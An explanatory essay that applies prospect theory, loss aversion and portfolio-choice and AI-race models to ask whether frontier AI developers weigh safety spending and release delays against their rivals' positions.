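# Do AI developers judge safety spending against their rivals? Reference points, loss aversion and the pace of releases

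## What it means to judge safety spending against a rival

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the most capable level. Each frontier developer divides its resources between making models more capable and making them less dangerous, while a few competitors do the same. In standard economics, a company responds to rivals because they affect its sales, hiring and prospects. Behavioural economics, which studies how people's choices depart from that kind of calculation, finds that people often judge an outcome by its distance from a reference point, and that falling short of that point affects them more than exceeding it by the same amount. If the people who run AI companies use a competitor's position as their reference point, their safety decisions could differ from those of a company that considers only how rivals affect its business.

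Suppose a developer can hold back its next model by six weeks to finish safety work. If its nearest competitor is three months behind, the delay halves the developer's lead. If the two are level, the delay puts the developer behind, and if the competitor is already three months ahead, the delay widens the gap. Gaps of that size are realistic. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote of his own company's six-week delay that US frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". The safety work is the same in all three cases. The question is whether the developer gives extra weight to falling behind, beyond what the lost customers and revenue would justify.

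### Why delay counts as safety spending

Safety spending here means the money, staff, computing power and time that a developer gives to reducing risk instead of advancing capability. People are most likely to overlook time, because no budget line records it. The alignment researcher Jan Leike includes it in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, where an alignment tax is any money, time or performance given up to get an AI system to behave as intended. His "development tax" covers researcher time, computing costs and pay for human feedback, which is roughly what an accountant would call a safety budget. His "time-to-deployment tax" is the calendar time between having a pretrained model and having one that is aligned well enough. (Leike also describes a performance tax, where the aligned model does worse than an unaligned one would. The definition used here excludes it because it is a weakness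 in the product, not a resource given to safety.) Leike counts time only after the pretrained model exists, but a developer can also wait before training begins, and that delay sets it back against rivals in the same way.

Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, goes further and treats a lead over competitors as something a company can spend. In his Plan C, a leading AI company spends a lead of two to nine months on work against misalignment, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend. A six-week delay would use up about 15% of a nine-month lead and about two thirds of a two-month one. A rival can also shrink the lead by releasing early, which leaves the leader less time for safety work even if it has not spent any.

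### Gains, losses and the value function

A reference point is the level against which someone judges an outcome as a gain or a loss. Loss aversion means giving a shortfall from that level more weight than a gain of the same size. Its strength is usually written as λ (lambda). At λ = 2 a loss counts twice as much as an equal gain, and at λ = 1 there is no loss aversion. Diminishing sensitivity means that each further step away from the reference point, in either direction, matters less than the one before.

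The best-known numbers come from Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, who put a long series of choices between gambles and sure amounts to 25 graduate students. Some questions offered an even chance of losing a stated sum or winning another. Against a possible loss of $100, the median student wanted a possible win of $202 before the gamble became acceptable. From the full set of answers the two psychologists fitted a value function, where x is the distance from the reference point:

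v(x) = x^0.88 for gains (x ≥ 0)

v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for losses (x < 0)

The 2.25 is the median student's λ. The exponent of 0.88, being below 1, produces diminishing sensitivity.

To apply the function to the six-week delay, let x be the developer's lead over its competitor in weeks. Nobody has fitted these parameters to weeks of lead, so the table illustrates the function's shape and is not a forecast.

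| Lead before the delay | Lead after it | Fall in value, λ = 2.25 | Fall in value, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 weeks ahead | 6 weeks ahead | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| 3 weeks ahead | 3 weeks behind | 8.5 | 5.3 |
| Level | 6 weeks behind | 10.9 | 4.8 |
| 12 weeks behind | 18 weeks behind | 8.6 | 3.8 |

Loss aversion makes no difference to the comfortable leader, who only gives up part of a gain. It more than doubles how much a developer that starts level minds the delay. A developer already 12 weeks behind minds it a little less, because of diminishing sensitivity, but still more than twice as much as the leader. The curvature is slight, though, and most of the difference between the developers comes from the change of slope at zero. That is one reason much applied work drops the exponent and uses a function with two straight segments, as O'Donoghue and Sprenger (2018) do in *Reference-Dependent Preferences*,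 a survey of the field.

The same survey shows that comparing outcomes with a fixed reference point changes choices only if gains and losses are weighted unequally. Suppose u(x) is what an outcome is worth in itself, r is the reference point, and η (eta) is the weight a person puts on the comparison. If gains and losses count equally (λ = 1), total value is u(x) + η[u(x) − u(r)], which rearranges to (1 + η)u(x) − ηu(r). The last term is a constant, and multiplying u(x) by a positive number doesn't change the ranking of options. A developer's managers could therefore compare themselves with a rival and still make the same choices as if they hadn't. This assumes that they put the same weight η on every comparison. If they cared about the comparison on capability but not on safety, their choices would tilt towards capability even at λ = 1.

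*Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) pooled 607 estimates of λ, the weight of losses relative to gains, from 150 articles and found a mean of 1.955, with a 95% interval from 1.82 to 2.10. Earlier meta-analyses found lower values. Healthcare Economist's *Kahneman and Tversky’s Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (2024) lists 1.49 or 1.73 for consumer brand choice, depending on the model, and 1.31 for gambles with gains and losses. The spread matters because at λ = 1.31, the delay that starts from a tie counts as a loss of 6.3 in the table's units, much closer to the 4.8 of a developer with no loss aversion than to 10.9. These estimates are for people, mostly in laboratories or shops, and no known study has estimated λ inside an AI developer.

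### Behind in what?

A delay of known length is not a gamble, so the version of the theory that applies most directly is the one for choices without risk. Tversky and Kahneman (1991), in *Loss Aversion in Riskless Choice*, proposed that losses and disadvantages weigh more than gains and advantages when people trade one good against another. In the form that O'Donoghue and Sprenger set out, each good has its own reference point and can have its own λ; a person might be loss averse about a mug and not about the money to buy it. An AI developer has at least three things it could hold up against a rival:

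- Its capability position: how capable its best model is, or how soon it arrives. Being behind the rival is the loss.
- Its safety outlay: how much it spends on safety. Spending more than the rival is the loss, because the rival has escaped a cost that the developer bears.
- Its safety standing: how safe its models and practices are. Being less safe than the rival is the loss.

Knowing that AI companies hate to fall behind is not enough to predict whether they will spend more or less on safety, because the effect depends on what they compare with their rivals. If a developer compares capabilities, loss aversion discourages safety spending that would let a rival draw ahead. If it compares safety budgets, loss aversion discourages spending more than the rival, since each dollar above the rival's budget hurts more than a dollar saved below it pleases. If it compares safety measures, loss aversion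 encourages spending. A developer whose rival has published more thorough tests or better protection against model theft falls short of its reference point, so it has a reason to spend until it catches up.

A six-week delay changes a developer's position against its rival on capability, safety standing and safety spending. For a developer that leads by three months on capability but has a reputation for careless releases, the delay shrinks its capability lead, a gain that loss aversion does not magnify, and reduces its shortfall in safety standing, which loss aversion does magnify. If the developer gives little weight to the rival's safety budget, loss aversion therefore makes it more willing to wait. If it were instead tied on capability and had a good reputation, the same degree of loss aversion would make it less willing to wait.

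The three comparisons also differ in how easy they are to make. A developer can test a rival's model on the day of release. It can also read the rival's published safety reports, but it can be less sure of what they leave out. It mostly has to guess how much the rival spends on safety.

### Candidates for the reference point

A rival benchmark is a reference point set by a competitor's past or current position. A company could use other reference points, and which one it uses can reverse the prediction of what it will do. For example, a company's new model might be far better than its previous one and better than the model its rival released last spring, but only as good as the one the rival released this week. The company has told investors to expect a launch this month, but its tests show that the new model still misses its own safety threshold. It must decide whether to wait six weeks.

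If the company compares itself with its own past, or with the model its rival had last spring, waiting only postpones part of a large gain. If it compares itself with the rival's current position, waiting turns a tie into a loss. Waiting is also a loss relative to expectations, and would be even if there were no rival. Under an absolute safety standard, which applies whatever competitors do, the company is already in the loss region and waiting is the way out.

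A rival's current position, unlike a past one such as last spring's model, can change in response to what the developer does. If both companies watch each other's current position, each one's choice shifts the other's reference point.

Prospect theory, which includes the value function, does not specify the reference point. O'Donoghue and Sprenger describe this as a powerful degree of freedom. It is a hazard here because an analyst who picks the reference point after seeing the decision can explain any outcome, attributing a delay to an absolute standard and a rushed launch to a rival benchmark. Köszegi and Rabin (2002) tried to close this gap by proposing that people's recent expectations, rather than the status quo, serve as the reference point.

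Experiments have found less support for expectations as a reference point. Baillon, Bleichrodt and Spinu (2020), in *Searching for the Reference Point*, tested six rules in choices with payoffs of up to a week's salary. More than 60% of participants used either the status quo or the largest amount they could be certain of getting. At most 20% used a rule based on expectations. None of the six rules involved another person's earnings, so the experiment did not test comparisons with rivals. Koedijk, Noussair and colleagues, in *Reference Point Formation*, did include peers. The status quo was the most common reference point, followed by a figure that the experimenter told participants to expect, and then by the average expected earnings of peers. Some people do use a social benchmark, but it was not the most common one in this setting, where nobody was competing.

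There is decent support for the idea that people are loss averse around a peer's position, as they are around other reference points. Linde and Sonnemans (2012), in *Social comparison and risky choices*, point to influential models of fairness in which earning less than others hurts more than earning more does, although they also cite an experiment in which people seemed to care more about getting ahead. It is less clear that diminishing sensitivity also applies. It predicts that people facing losses will seek risk, because falling further hurts only a little more when they are already far down. Linde and Sonnemans paired participants, had them play a pricing game, showed each a photograph of the other, and then let one choose between lotteries while the other's pay was fixed. People who could at best equal their partner took fewer risks than people who could at worst equal them, the reverse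 of the prediction. By contrast, in *Social Reference Points and Risk Taking*, a later experiment by Schwerter, participants who saw peers with higher earnings became less cautious. The table's last row depends on this contested prediction, as does any claim that a developer far behind will gamble to catch up.

The period a decision-maker considers also matters. O'Donoghue and Sprenger note that considering many choices together can soften the sharp change in value at the reference point. A six-week delay may look like a defeat to a team that judges one launch, but seem minor to a board that reviews three years of launches.

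### Ordinary competition can look the same

Suppose a rival releases a stronger model and a developer responds by cutting a safety test short. Loss aversion would produce that response, but so would ordinary competition, in which companies respond to rivals because rivals affect their payoffs. Without any loss aversion, the developer may simply expect customers to leave and want to keep them. Axios used the term "prisoner's dilemma" in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by pressing on whatever the other does, though both would prefer that both slow down, and companies can get stuck in one without being loss averse.

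Reacting more strongly to falling behind than to pulling ahead does not prove loss aversion either. If many customers buy only the best model, a company loses more revenue by dropping from first place to second than it would gain by extending its lead. Its profits then have a kink at the rival's position, much like the kink in the value function, so a manager who cares only about profit will react the same way.

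In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices won them over, and that those companies "almost without fail" then take more interest in the practice. This is a chief executive's account of his own company's influence, and he gives no figures. If it is accurate, rivals do respond to a safety shortfall, but they do so because they lose staff over it, which is ordinary competition for talent. A delay is also not always a commercial sacrifice. In *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, Nolan (2026) reported that the company's shares jumped on the news.

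Amodei also says Anthropic has many times given up revenue or a good part of its commercial lead for its mission. If so, that could reflect a low λ, an absolute safety standard, or a bet that a reputation for safety will eventually be profitable. The decisions alone cannot show which. Distinguishing loss aversion from ordinary competition requires cases in which the reference point moves while the commercial payoff stays the same.

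## How a reference point changes an investor's portfolio

Economists have used mathematical models to study in detail how investors divide their money between a safe asset and a risky one when the reference point changes but the payoffs don't. The results apply to AI developers only by analogy, but they separate the effects of loss aversion from those of diminishing sensitivity and plain rivalry, which is hard to do by watching a company.

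### The investor without a reference point

Most of this work starts from a model that the economist Robert Merton published in 1969. An investor can hold a riskless asset and a stock, can trade at any moment, and cares only about how much wealth she ends up with. If μ is the stock's expected annual return above the riskless rate, σ is its volatility and γ is her aversion to risk, the best share of her wealth to hold in the stock is

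μ / (γσ²)

With an expected extra return of 5%, volatility of 20% and relative risk aversion of γ = 2, the investor holds 62.5% of her wealth in the risky asset. That share is the same whether she has just doubled her money or lost half of it, and whether she has one year left or twenty.

### Close to the reference point and below it

Now suppose the investor has the value function from prospect theory, with Tversky and Kahneman's parameters (a loss-aversion coefficient λ of 2.25 and an exponent of 0.88). Someone offers her an even chance of winning or losing $10. Whether she wants the bet depends on where her wealth is relative to her reference point.

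| Wealth before the bet | Change in expected value if she takes it |
|---|---|
| $20 above the reference point | −0.2 |
| At the reference point | −4.7 |
| $10 below the reference point | +1.4 |

When the investor is at her reference point, the possible loss counts more than twice as much as the possible gain. When she is $20 above it, she stays in the gain region whether she wins or loses, so the bet hardly matters to her. When she is $10 below it, winning would erase her loss, and losing would less than double her pain because of diminishing sensitivity, so she accepts the bet.

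Berkelaar and Kouwenberg (2000), in *Optimal Portfolio Choice Under Loss Aversion*, solved the full problem for an investor who trades continuously. Let W be her wealth on the day she takes stock, and r her reference point. She maximises the expected value of v(W − r), where v is the value function. She cannot spend more than she starts with, and W cannot fall below zero. (They leave out another part of prospect theory, people's tendency to misweight probabilities.)

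The solution depends on what a dollar costs in each possible state of the market. Let ζ be today's price of a dollar that arrives only in a given state, divided by the probability of that state. It is high for slumps, when everyone is short of money. If gains and losses share the exponent α, the investor plans to end with

W = r + (α / yζ)^(1/(1−α)) in states where ζ is below a cut-off

W = 0 in states where ζ is at or above the cut-off

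Here y is a constant that makes the plan cost exactly her starting wealth. She never plans to end up slightly below the reference point r, because money that leaves her just short does her little good. She gives up the expensive states entirely and uses the savings to reach r in the cheaper ones. Berkelaar and Kouwenberg show that part of this plan is the bet that someone would buy to maximise the chance of reaching r. The rest is an ordinary growth investment that gives her some upside.

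Her share in stocks follows a V shape as her wealth changes. When she is comfortably ahead, she behaves much like Merton's investor. As her wealth falls towards the level she wants to protect, she moves money into the riskless asset. If it keeps falling, she buys stocks again to try to break even. With more time left, she holds more stock if she is ahead and less if she is behind.

In this model, the investor gambles because of diminishing sensitivity, not loss aversion. Stronger loss aversion (a higher λ) shrinks the set of states in which the investor ends with nothing, while a higher reference point enlarges it. *Risk Seeking*, a working paper on the same value function, reports that an investor shows no risk-seeking behaviour if the function is two straight segments that meet at a kink, which removes diminishing sensitivity.

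The investor's appetite for risk also depends on how far she is below the reference point. Berkelaar and Kouwenberg modified the value function so that she becomes risk averse again after very large losses. They cite experiments by Thaler and Johnson (1990), in which people accepted gambles that could bring them back to even and avoided those that could not. With this change, she gambles when moderately behind and stops when the reference point is out of reach.

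The model yields no simple answer on whether loss-averse investors hold less stock overall. The 2000 paper stresses that these investors hold a lot, partly because Tversky and Kahneman's parameters imply little risk aversion over gains. The published version, by Berkelaar, Kouwenberg and Post (2004), reports that a loss-averse investor with a horizon under five years starts with considerably less stock than one with a smooth utility function. They also estimated loss aversion from historical US stock market data and could not separate it from ordinary risk aversion, which suggests that λ would be hard to estimate from a few companies' release dates.

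### When no best portfolio exists

He and Zhou (2011), in *Portfolio choice under cumulative prospect theory*, reduced the problem to a single period and put the misweighting of probabilities back in. They found that the investor's value is neither concave nor convex in the amount of stock she holds, so the usual search for a single peak can fail, and there may be no best amount.

A simple case shows why. Suppose the riskless asset pays nothing, the stock rises 10% or falls 5% with equal chances, and the reference point is what the investor would have had without the stock. If she holds q dollars of stock, her expected value is

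½ q^0.88 × (0.10^0.88 − λ × 0.05^0.88)

The bracket doesn't depend on q. When λ is below about 1.84, the bracket is positive, and she always wants to borrow more and buy more stock. When λ is above that value, she holds no stock. Published estimates of λ fall both above and below 1.84.

He and Zhou define the large-loss aversion degree as how much more losses weigh than gains when both are very large, and show that it is critical to whether the problem has a sensible answer. Jin and Zhou (2007), in *Behavioral Portfolio Selection in Continuous Time*, similarly found that, with continuous trading, stronger loss aversion makes it more likely that a best portfolio exists. In Berkelaar and Kouwenberg's version, wealth cannot fall below zero, which limits how much the investor can lose. A company's funding might limit its losses in a similar way, in which case the size of its gamble would reflect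 how much it could borrow as well as its loss aversion.

### When the reference point moves

Berkelaar and Kouwenberg keep the reference point, r, fixed. They note that it could be the investor's current assets, the price she paid for a stock, a debt she has to pay or a level of wealth she aspires to. Some of these change as she gains and loses money.

If r is the status quo, it eventually adjusts to her current wealth. An investor who is $10 down and still measures herself against her old wealth takes the bet in the table. Once she accepts the loss, her new wealth becomes the reference point and she refuses the same bet. People may not adjust equally to gains and losses. CXO Advisory's *Reference Price Adjustments for Winners and Losers* summarises four laboratory experiments by Grant, Xie and Soman, with 60 to 95 university students, in which participants were more likely to update their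 reference price for an investment that had gained than for one that had lost. The table implies that such people would sell their winners, because they are back at the kink, where they are cautious, and keep their losers in the hope of breaking even. Economists have long observed this pattern among investors and call it the disposition effect.

If expectations set the reference point, as Köszegi and Rabin proposed, choosing a portfolio becomes circular, because what an investor expects depends on what she plans to do. In the 2006 version of their theory, a plan is a "personal equilibrium" if she would still want to carry it out once she expected to, and more than one plan can qualify. Guasoni and Meireles-Rodrigues (2023) give an example in which an investor with a horizon of about 5.2 years starts with 16% in stocks, compared with about 49% under Merton's formula. At shorter horizons she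 has several personal equilibria, and the range of stock holdings they cover widens as the horizon shrinks. Two investors with the same preferences and opportunities could therefore hold quite different portfolios because they had expected different ones.

A reference point can also adjust slowly. In a model by van Bilsen, Laeven and Nijman (2020), *Consumption and Portfolio Choice Under Loss Aversion and Endogenous Updating of the Reference Level*, a person who loses wealth delays cutting her spending, and delays longer the more her reference level responds to her past spending. She invests cautiously in normal times and usually more boldly after very good or very bad outcomes. Pagel found a similar delay in a model of lifetime saving with expectations as the reference point. People in that model postpone a painful cut in spending until their expectations have come down.

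All this assumes that people foresee how their reference point will move. Strub and Li (2020), in *Failing to Foresee the Updating of the Reference Point Leads to Time-Inconsistent Investment*, compared investors who foresee this with investors who don't, and found that the latter make plans they later abandon. Suppose an investor plans to keep her stock if it gains $20, because a further bet from there would leave her only 0.2 worse off, and a small expected profit would make up for that. By the time she has the $20, she regards it as hers. The same bet would now leave her 4.7 worse off, so she sells.

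A developer that plans to use its lead for safety could run into the same problem. If its managers' reference point is a tie, giving up six weeks of a 12-week lead reduces the value they place on their position by 4.1, in the units used earlier for the six-week delay. If they have come to think of the 12-week lead as normal, the same six weeks are a loss from the reference point, and the reduction is 10.9. Nobody has tested whether this happens in AI companies, but if it does, a promise to use a future lead for safety would be harder to keep than it seemed when the company made it.

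### Investors who compare themselves with each other

Fund managers often compete on how they do against other managers, since clients move their money to the winners. Lacker and Zariphopoulou (2017), in *Mean Field and N-Agent Games for Optimal Investment Under Relative Performance Criteria*, modelled this with a group of managers, each of whom maximises the expected value of

−exp[−(Xᵢ − θᵢX̄) / δᵢ]

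Xᵢ is manager i's final wealth, X̄ is the average final wealth of the group, and δᵢ is the manager's tolerance for risk. The competition weight θᵢ runs from 0 to 1. Xᵢ − θᵢX̄ equals (1 − θᵢ)Xᵢ + θᵢ(Xᵢ − X̄), so a manager with θᵢ = 0 cares only about her own wealth, and one with θᵢ = 1 cares only about the difference between her wealth and the average.

Suppose they can all buy the same stock. In equilibrium, where no manager can do better by changing her holding alone, each holds Merton's amount plus a fraction θᵢ of the group's average holding. Averaging over the group and solving gives the amount that manager i invests:

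πᵢ = (δᵢ + θᵢδ̄ / (1 − θ̄)) × μ/σ²

where δ̄ and θ̄ are the group averages. If everyone is alike, a competition weight of 0.5 doubles the stock each manager holds, and a weight of 0.9 multiplies it by ten. At a weight of 1 there is no equilibrium of this kind, because everyone wants to hold more than the average.

The managers take this extra risk to hedge. When the stock rises, their rivals' wealth rises too, and a manager who holds too little of it falls behind. If each manager trades a separate stock and the stocks share no common risk, holding more of one's own stock gives no protection against rivals' gains, so each manager goes back to holding Merton's amount.

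Even in finance, competition doesn't always make people take more risk. Lacker and Zariphopoulou repeated the analysis for managers who compare returns instead of dollar amounts and have constant relative risk aversion, γ. With γ = 2, a competition weight of 0.5 for everyone raises the 62.5% share in the earlier example to about 83%. With γ = 0.5, a strong appetite for risk, the same weight cuts the share from 250% to about 167%.

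These managers are not loss averse, because their utility has no kink at the rivals' position, and a manager who has fallen behind invests in the same way as one who is ahead. So if behaviour changes sharply when someone drops behind a rival, this kind of rivalry alone doesn't explain it. However, *Competitive optimal portfolio selection in a non-Markovian financial market* (Wang, Xu and Zhang, 2024) lets interest rates and returns vary randomly over time, and in its equilibrium a manager's investment does depend on her wealth, even without loss aversion. Evidence of loss aversion would therefore have to show a break in behaviour at the rival's level, not just some dependence on position.

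### Adding loss aversion around a rival's wealth

*Nash Equilibria for Relative Investors via No-Arbitrage Arguments* (Bäuerle and Göll, 2021) includes an example in which investor i has the S-shaped value function, with a kink at her reference point. That reference point is the other investors' total final wealth multiplied by θᵢ/n, where n is the number of investors. She also will not accept falling short of it by more than a set amount.

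Because everyone trades in the same market, the investor can buy her rivals' final wealth. Its price today is the money they started with, however they invest it. She spends part of her capital copying the fraction of their portfolios that makes up her reference point, and invests the rest as a loss-averse person with no rivals would. If two identical investors both have θ = 1, each one's reference point is half the other's wealth. Each then holds twice as much stock as the second part of her portfolio contains, because the first part copies half of the other's holdings.

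In this model, therefore, rivalry makes investors copy one another, while loss aversion affects only how they respond to the gap between their own wealth and the reference point. Bäuerle and Göll also find that the investors would choose the same portfolios if they maximised a weighted sum of everyone's utility. So the competition doesn't create a prisoner's dilemma, which is what worries people most about AI development.

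In later work the same two mathematicians replaced the kink with a target. *Relative Portfolio Optimization via a Value at Risk Based Constraint* (Bäuerle and Göll, 2025) studies investors who must beat a fraction β of a rival's wealth with at least a given probability. Suppose two investors with ordinary logarithmic utility start with $100 and $60, and the poorer one must reach 80% of the richer one's wealth with 70% probability. She doesn't have enough money to do that in every case. In equilibrium the richer investor keeps the portfolio he would have chosen anyway. The poorer one chooses a portfolio with which, in 70% of cases, she does as well as if she had started with $80, and in the other 30%, only as well as if she had started with about $13. If she started with less than $56, she couldn't meet the target and no equilibrium would exist.

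So a person without loss aversion or an S-shaped value function can still take a large gamble to catch up if she has to meet a target that depends on a rival. An AI company whose investors insisted that it match the leader could behave the same way. An outsider might then wrongly attribute the company's desperate bet to its managers' psychology.

Choi and Jeon (2026), in *Consumption Inertia, Peer Comparisons, and Downside Risk*, apply loss aversion to changes over time. The households in their model dislike changing their standard of living relative to their peers', and loss aversion makes them put it off. Within a band, a household keeps its relative standard fixed, so its spending follows its peers' spending. It cuts its relative standard only when it reaches the edge of the band.

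Choi and Jeon then ask what happens when the peers become slightly richer while the household's own wealth and everyone's initial spending stay the same. If the household cares about its peers and its risk aversion is above 1, it moves closer to the point where it has to cut spending, so a smaller fall in the market will trigger a cut. The share of its wealth in stocks barely changes. A financial adviser who looks only at current spending and holdings would miss the added risk. By analogy, a developer's safety budget could hold steady while its rivals raised money, even though a smaller setback would now lead the developer to cut it.

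### Catching up and keeping up

In Andrew Abel's 1990 model of "catching up with the Joneses", people compare their consumption with what their peers consumed in the past. Jordi Galí's 1994 model of "keeping up with the Joneses" uses peers' current consumption instead. The difference matters for portfolios because an investor knows the past benchmark when she invests, while the current one can still change.

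Suppose an investor has $120 and a peer has $80, of which $50 is in stocks. She values only the amount by which her wealth exceeds the benchmark, with γ = 2 and the market from the first example, and the riskless asset pays nothing. Her margin is $40, and she puts 62.5% of it, or $25, into stocks. If the benchmark is the peer's past wealth of $80, she keeps the other $95 safe. If it is the peer's current wealth, she also copies the peer's $50 in stocks, for a total of $75. The same person with the same peer holds three times as much stock because the benchmark moves with the market. (An investor who looks several periods ahead would hold something in between, since her peer's wealth today is her benchmark tomorrow.)

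With loss aversion, an investor's reaction to a crash also depends on which of the two benchmarks she uses. If she compares herself with her peers' past wealth, she falls below her reference point along with everyone else, and she may take more risk to get back to it. If she compares herself with their current wealth and holds the same assets, she does not fall behind, because their wealth has fallen too. If AI developers judge themselves by their rivals' current position, a delay that applies equally to all of them should hurt far less than one that a single company takes alone. Ordinary competition predicts the same difference, so observing it would not show which explanation is correct.

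### What an investor can do that a developer cannot

Bäuerle and Göll's solution starts with an investor who buys investments that match her rivals' results at a known price. A developer can buy shares in a listed rival, but those pay money, and it would need months of capability. Investors can also adjust their holdings gradually, while a developer can't partly undo the release of a model.

It is also unclear what a developer's risky asset would be. A company that has fallen behind might bet on an unusual research idea and keep its safety tests unchanged, or it might skip the tests to save six weeks. Either could bring it back to its reference point, and the portfolio models don't predict which is more likely.

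Most of these investors also know the odds. Berkelaar and Kouwenberg found that investors gamble more to break even when extreme returns are common and large falls are likelier than large rises, but they still know those probabilities. In *Robust Nash Equilibria in Competitive Investment and Consumption Games with Relative Performance*, Du, Liang and Wu (2026) drop that assumption and have each investor prepare for the worst case within a known range. With a single stock, the worst case is the highest volatility, but with several stocks and strong competition it can be the lowest level of shared volatility, because shared swings move the rivals' average as well as the investor's own wealth. Rivalry can thus change which risks investors prepare for. A developer knows less than these investors, who at least know the range. It may have no good estimate of the chance that a skipped test would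 have caught a dangerous fault, and other people would bear much of the harm if it guessed wrong.

Investors in these models have little or no influence over their benchmark. When Lacker and Zariphopoulou let the number of managers grow without limit, no single manager can affect the average. Choi and Jeon allow a household in a small group to shift the benchmark through its own spending. They prove that the policies from the large-group model are still an equilibrium, but the proof holds the other households' plans fixed. A frontier developer has only a few close rivals, and they can change their plans in response to its own.

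## AI race models without loss aversion

Several researchers have modelled AI races between developers who want to win and to avoid a disaster but are not loss averse. The developers in these models still do much of what an observer might attribute to loss aversion, such as cutting safety when their lead shrinks. The models are based on assumptions and illustrative numbers, not data from AI companies.

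### The winner's safety level

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the earliest of these models. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is the "enmity" between teams. At e = 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. When μ is high, capability affects who wins much more than skipping precautions does.

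If all the teams know one another's capabilities, the most capable team wins, and its safety level is its lead over the runner-up divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. If the lead is 0.2 and e is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. To overtake it, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety below 0.2, which would give it a payoff below 0.2. It expects 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 from losing, so it doesn't try. If the leader chose 0.5 instead, the runner-up could win with a safety level just under 0.3, which is better than the 0.25 it would expect from losing. A leader whose lead halves therefore halves its safety level, even without loss aversion.

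Armstrong and colleagues also worked out the risk when teams know less. With e = 1 and μ = 1.5, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities, not even its own | 25% | 70% |
| Only its own capability | 50% | 75% |
| Every team's capability | 52% | 75% |

Adding teams usually raises the risk, but it lowers the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against a larger field. With e = 0.5 and μ = 6, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 2.1% to 0.5%. Risk in this model is always lowest when teams know nothing about capabilities, because each team chooses its safety level once and can use what it knows about the others only to decide how much safety to give up.

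### How much of the hurry comes from rivalry

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide limited resources between speed, which improves their chance of being first to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks), and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe. When more firms share the same total resources, the industry spends a larger share on speed. Above a critical number of firms, each one races even though it expects a loss from succeeding. Dziuda explains, in an account by UChicago Harris (2026), that a catastrophe caused by a rival would also hit a firm that had dropped out, so the firm may as well try to win. An executive who warns that AI could be catastrophic but keeps building it could therefore be acting on ordinary incentives.

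Giving each firm more resources always speeds up the race in this model. Below the critical number of firms, the extra resources also make a catastrophe less likely, because firms spend part of them on safety, but above that number they make a catastrophe more likely.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to quantify the separate incentives. His model covers the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. Three labs each choose a fixed share of their computing power for capability research, while 5% goes to safety. A slower lab reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. If no catastrophe occurs, one lab wins a commercial prize, and finishing early improves a lab's odds of winning it.

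Gan asks how much an extra month of delay must reduce the hazard, or accumulated risk of catastrophe, before a lab will accept it. The answer is

Nd + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of labs, d is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds, and π is the prize's share of the labs' total value. With three labs, d = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the required reduction is about 8.3 percentage points, made up as follows:

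- 0.25 points for impatience, which a single rule for all three labs would also have to overcome.
- 0.50 points because each lab counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds.
- 7.5 points for the contest over the prize.

In one model, racing labs put half their computing power into capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they all follow the rule that is best for them as a group, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 6%. The 18 months and the 75% are judgements rather than measurements, and come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

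The 7.5 points are a remainder, because Gan assumed that racing labs would choose a 50% research share and then set κ to produce it. If real labs hurried partly because they hated falling behind, this method would attribute that haste to the contest. The contest's estimated importance also depends on whether it is removed first or second in the calculation. Removing it first closes 91% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule, compared with only 39% if it is removed second. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, those figures drop to 69% and 20%.

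Copying a rival's low standards doesn't require loss aversion either. In Polborn's (2025) *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, each player chooses how tightly to restrain its own technology. Looser restraint improves its odds of winning, but the risk to everyone depends only on the least restrained player. A player more careful than that rival gives up some chance of winning without making anyone safer, so it loosens its restraint to match. Loosening it further would add to the risk. Each player's payoff therefore has a kink at the rival's level of restraint, even without loss aversion.

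In equilibrium all the players choose the same safety level, and the player who most wants to win determines which levels are possible. Unlike in the models above, two competitors are the worst case here if they care much less about winning than about avoiding catastrophe. This is because a small loosening of safety is less likely to decide who wins when there are more players.

### What leaders and laggards do

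Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let firms respond to each other as the race goes on. Two firms choose their speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Meanwhile a safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research can handle, rises at a steady speed g, which is below 1. When the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. Firm i's profit at any moment is

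exp(αAᵢ − βAⱼ)

where Aᵢ is its own capability and Aⱼ its rival's, and α is larger than β.

Two patterns of behaviour matter. In the racing pattern, both firms always go at full speed. In the pacing pattern, the laggard goes at full speed until it catches up with the leader. The leader may race for a while, but if safety is not too far behind, it then holds back until its rival or the threshold reaches it. Once both firms are at the threshold, they advance with it at speed g.

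Which pattern can last depends on the effective hazard h, the constant rate of disaster that would give endless racing its actual value.

| Effective hazard | Pattern that can last |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing |
| Between the two limits | Either |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing |

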